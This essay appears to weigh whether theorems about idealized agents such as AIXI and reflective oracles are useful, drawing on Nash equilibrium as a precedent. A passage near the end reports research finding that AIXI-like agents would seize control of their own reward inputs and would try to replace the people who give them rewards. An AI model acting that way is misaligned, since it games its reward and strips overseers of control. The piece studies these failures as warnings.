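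Jacob disputed this history. In his account, graphical models quickly replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while hand-written systems dominated robotics, computer vision and speech recognition for decades, until neural networks began to replace them. The success of neural networks since supports Jacob's view of which methods would work. It doesn't settle whether people need better theory to understand the resulting systems, and Soares wanted better theory mainly for that purpose.

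Another commenter granted that spare computing power does no harm in itself, but thought that assuming it "might direct your attention towards wrong parts of the search space". AIXI can replace every rough model of the world with a more accurate one, so researchers who start from AIXI ask what happens to a goal about diamond when the most accurate model contains no carbon atoms. An agent with limited resources would keep several models and switch between them as needed, so its problem is to keep the idea of diamond connected across all of them. The commenter expected AI researchers to solve this problem anyway, because no general AI could work without a solution.

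I find this objection stronger than Jacob's because it depends only on whether the idealized question resembles the practical one, not on whether computing power is harmful. We have to check that resemblance for each idealization.

A further objection implies that reflective oracles solve a problem created by assuming that agents have unlimited resources. One commenter argued that if two agents both have unlimited resources, neither can work out what the other will do, so researchers "get a bunch of paradox theorems" that make their job harder. The commenter argued that researchers should instead assume finite resources from the start and consider the limit only at the end.

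This is partly right. If two programs have a million steps each, neither can run the other in full and still have time to act on the result. Both must guess, so there is no infinite regress. But their guesses must still be consistent, because the game itself requires it, as in Matching Pennies. Limiting computation therefore removes the need for an oracle but not the need for an equilibrium. The players in Kosoy's *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* have limited resources from the start, and they still end up in a bounded version of Nash equilibrium.

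### Models or designs

A similar dispute arose in 2025 over agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that it was hard even to think of relevant experiments. He thought researchers already had enough information about agents but did not understand it. He argued that people who have encountered the idea of a computing machine can work out much of the theory of computation without experiments.

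An anonymous commenter replied that only observation can show whether a mathematical model describes anything real. Computation may also be unusual in how neatly it can be formalized. People and current AI systems behave like agents in some respects, and AI systems are easy to experiment on. The commenter therefore asked why anyone should trust a theory of future agents that gives no insight into either. Another participant listed concepts that began with pure thought, including Turing machines and Einstein's ideas about simultaneity. The commenter answered that scientists had later compared such ideas with observations and had rejected many others.

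Cole Wyeth, lead author of the 2025 paper on the grain of truth problem, has a more limited aim. In the forum post *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth treats AIXI and reflective oracles as models of intelligent agents and does not plan to build either. AIXI seems a reasonable model of an agent much smarter than anything it deals with, and reflective oracles seem a reasonable model of similarly intelligent agents that reason about one another. Wyeth and colleagues similarly say they use computability theory "only as a conceptual tool" for solving a problem in game theory.

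Wyeth is more comfortable using such models to show that a safety plan will fail than to show that it will work. A plan that works for an idealized agent may still fail if the real agent differs slightly, because a highly capable agent can exploit small errors. As in Myerson's test for institutional reforms, if a plan fails even with an ideally rational agent, making the agent smarter won't fix the plan.

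A commenter on the post arranged theories of agents on a scale according to how closely they match real code:

- theorems about the exact program that someone runs
- theorems about a similar algorithm that would be feasible in principle
- theorems about an algorithm that merely inspired the program
- theorems about something like AIXI, which bears little resemblance to any program in use

For safety, the commenter wanted theories as close as possible to the exact program. More distant models could still reveal threats, provide a backup, or show whether a theory was heading in the right direction. Wyeth thought it unrealistic to expect anything better than the last two levels.

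Another commenter, who had helped write a paper on how this research could pay off, said that researchers at MIRI had mostly wanted to clear up their own confusion. They gave up largely because progress was slow and, as systems based on language models advanced, they no longer expected to finish in time. A theory that is valuable in the long run can still come too late for the people who wanted it, and the historical precedents were slow. Practical chess programs took 47 years to catch up with Shannon's idea, and 55 years passed between Nash's theorem and the first proof that equilibria are hard to find.

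### How far the resemblance goes

The precedent gives some support to the stronger conclusion, that theorems about idealized agents are likely to be valuable, if those theorems resemble Nash's in the ways that made it useful. The main differences are:

| | Equilibrium of a finite game | Complete reflective oracle | AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | A finite list of probabilities | Answers to infinitely many queries | A plan for an endless series of observations |
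| Why it exists | Fixed-point theorem | Infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem | It is a best response to fixed beliefs |
| Can a program confirm a correct proposal? | Yes, to any chosen ε | No | No |
| How computable it is | Computable to any chosen ε, but probably intractable | Limit-computable at best | Not limit-computable, though nearly optimal agents are |

In a finite game, the set of mixed strategies meets the conditions of the fixed-point theorems. In infinite-dimensional spaces, researchers must choose a notion of convergence and check that the conditions hold, which is easy to get wrong. One forum researcher found that the conditions of Kakutani's theorem had not been checked in an argument for oracles that produce correlated equilibria. The result survived only for finitely many players with finitely many moves.

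There are also uncountably many reflective oracles, because the definition allows so much freedom about programs that never stop. A claim that holds under one oracle may be false under another. Economists face a similar problem when a game has several equilibria, and they often deal with it by proving results that hold in every equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues proved a result of this type for reflective oracles. If an ordinary program can estimate a probability distribution over sequences to any chosen precision, then programs with access to any reflective oracle can sample from it exactly. It remains open whether programs can sample from any other distributions under every reflective oracle.

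Checking an equilibrium is fast, even for someone who doesn't know how to find one. In a two-player game with 100 actions per player, it takes about 20,000 multiplications to compute the expected payoff of every action for both players. Economists rely on this when they use equilibrium as a benchmark, but nobody can confirm a complete oracle this way.

Part of the theory is still testable. It predicts Nash equilibria in ordinary finite games, and an observer who knows the players' strategies can check whether they form one. The theorem about learning in repeated games is harder to test because it sets no time by which play must approach equilibrium, so no finite record of play could refute it.

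The difference between intractable and uncomputable matters most for prediction. A company that needs an equilibrium of a game with twenty actions per player can compute one today, because hardness becomes a serious obstacle only as games grow. A complete reflective oracle is not computable at any size. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the laws of physics in the agent's world are computable only with access to the oracle. If ordinary programs can simulate our physics to any chosen precision, nobody could build such an agent here. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an agent's beliefs can converge even if its world makes no use of the oracle, but the agent itself still needs one.

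Researchers have also found many more ways around hardness in games, such as linear programming for zero-sum games and correlated equilibrium, than in theories of idealized agents. The latter have Kosoy's bounded predictors, the more limited oracle that Meulemans and colleagues introduced, and a few approximations of AIXI. This may be partly because few people have looked for them. MIRI had only three researchers when Soares wrote his defence.

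Some researchers who favour unbounded theories also worry that these theories leave out an important problem. An agent with limited computing power has to decide how far to trust its own future reasoning, and an agent that never makes mistakes doesn't face that decision in the same way.

Economists have compared Nash equilibrium with real behaviour for decades, in markets, laboratories and games such as poker. Theories of reflective oracles have almost no comparable record. The comparison is a little unfair, because reflective oracles date only from 2015 and Nash's papers also attracted little attention at first. But Arrow and Debreu used Nash's approach on a central problem in economics within four years, and reflective oracles have had no similar use outside the study of idealized agents.

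Within that field, the existence theorem has already been useful to people who didn't need to compute the oracle. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Some practical AI systems do something similar when they train a model to imitate the results of an expensive search, so that they can search less next time. Catt and colleagues' argument that Self-AIXI would come to act optimally assumed that its own strategy was among those it considered possible, but they didn't construct a set of strategies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct one. This is the same kind of service that Arrow and Debreu's proof performed for Walras's equations, since it shows that an assumption can be satisfied. (Another assumption in the original argument still has no known example.)

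Nash's theorem is a problematic choice of precedent because people remember it for having succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 theories had relied on existence theorems with intractable solutions, and only ten had become important. Someone who studied just those ten would find that intractability had ruined none of them, and would learn nothing about the other 990. The anonymous critic of agent foundations made the same point about mathematics in general, arguing that people hear about the abstract ideas that later became useful, while the rest are forgotten. The participant who defended pure thought replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. That may justify funding a speculative field, but it gives no reason to expect any particular theory in the field to succeed.

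Market equilibrium is a less favourable precedent. The proof that an equilibrium exists still holds, but Scarf's examples of cycling prices undermined the hope that markets would generally move toward it. A theory of idealized agents could likewise have a valid existence theorem while its account of behaviour remains in doubt.

None of this affects the more modest conclusion. A single counterexample refutes a general rule even if someone chose it because it was famous.

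### What reflective oracles share with Nash's theorem

For reflective oracles, the argument from precedent can rest on more than a resemblance to Nash equilibrium. The agents in a game play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries, so in that part of the theory, a theorem about equilibria is also a theorem about oracles.

The benefits carry over directly. In the election game that illustrated linear programming, candidate 1 gets 3 or −1 by picking the economy, depending on whether candidate 2 picks morality or tax cuts, and −2 or 1 by picking society. Let *p* be the probability that candidate 1 picks the economy and *q* the probability that candidate 2 picks morality. After rescaling each candidate's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, the programs that the two agents ask the oracle about return 1 with these probabilities:

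- candidate 1's program: 1/2 + (7*q* − 2)/10
- candidate 2's program: 1/2 + (3 − 7*p*)/10

If *q* were above 2/7, the oracle would have to make candidate 1 always choose the economy. Candidate 2's program would then return 1 with probability 0.1, so the oracle would have to make *q* zero. The other cases fail in similar ways, and the only consistent answers are *p* = 3/7 and *q* = 2/7. Linear programming found these same probabilities, so a computer can quickly calculate the answers every reflective oracle must give here.

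The drawbacks carry over as well. Finding reflective answers is PPAD-hard in general, and when a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. The perfect reasoner is also a good first approximation to real agents only if they come closer to its behaviour as their computing power grows, just as a physicist who ignores friction expects the error to shrink as surfaces become smoother. In a small game, agents may well do so. But if PPAD problems are hard, an agent far more capable than any person could still have no reliable way to find even an approximate equilibrium in a large game without helpful structure.

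Fallenstein and colleagues suggest another use for the theory that avoids this problem. Unlike AIXI, real agents have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about. An agent with a reflective oracle reasons perfectly but can be part of its world. Comparing it with AIXI could show which difficulties come from being part of the world, and comparing it with real agents could show which come from limited computing power. Researchers can make these comparisons by proving theorems, without running the oracle.

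Work on reflective oracles also lends some support to Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to start with an equilibrium strategy when strategies are private. If your opponent in rock, paper, scissors has usually chosen rock, you might sensibly choose paper, although the equilibrium is to randomize evenly. But they prove that such players eventually approach equilibrium, and they regard this theorem as a justification of Nash's concept. Justifying Nash equilibrium and reflective oracles only by each other would be circular. The argument from precedent avoids this because economists valued Nash's theorem for other reasons long before anyone defined a reflective oracle.

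The shared theorems cover only the agents' queries in finite games and certain finite lists of queries. A complete oracle must also answer queries about programs that may never stop. The uncomputability comes from this requirement, and Nash's theorem offers no precedent for it.

### AIXI and other idealized agents

AIXI doesn't have this link to Nash's theorem. Its beliefs about the environment are fixed in advance, and its strategy is a best response to them. Because the beliefs don't depend on the strategy, there is no circularity of the kind Nash had to resolve, and proving that such a strategy exists doesn't require a fixed-point theorem.

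AIXI has no way to handle meeting another AIXI agent. Each agent considers only environments that programs can generate, and no program can generate the other agent's behaviour. In repeated Matching Pennies, each would therefore give zero probability to what the other is really doing. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires that probability to be positive (a "grain of truth"), so it can't show that the two agents would approach equilibrium. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explicitly describes AIXI as separate from its environment, sending it actions and receiving observations and rewards in return. A real agent also has to deal with problems inside itself, such as a subprogram that it starts for one purpose and that becomes powerful enough to pursue another.

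The chess precedent suits AIXI better. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare AIXI to an idealized chess computer that considers every possible sequence of moves. They place its study in a tradition of working out what future machines could do before anyone can build them. Turing analysed computers this way in the 1930s, and other scientists analysed spaceflight before Sputnik. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking information. Computer security researchers then worked on it.

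Several results about agents like AIXI are similar warnings. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that some of these agents would take control of their own inputs to maximize their reward, much as a rat will keep pressing a lever that stimulates its brain. Daniel Dewey argued that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace them with something more reliable. Researchers then proposed agents that would avoid these problems, such as agents whose goals are defined in terms of their model of the world instead of a reward signal.

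Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude the original AIXI from exploratory engineering because it is uncomputable. They rely on finite versions instead, and point out that the warnings don't depend on infinite computation. This is a better defence than any precedent, because it shows that the conclusions still hold without the unrealistic assumption. One approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man, though Muehlhauser and Hibbard note that some experts doubt that approximating AIXI will lead to human-level AI.

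Other theories of idealized agents need their own defence. For example, researchers spent about nine years studying on paper how an agent could justify building a successor with the same goals and equal or greater ability, and their best solution still didn't satisfy them. Nash's theorem can't serve as a precedent for that work, because the researchers didn't yet have a satisfactory existence theorem to defend.
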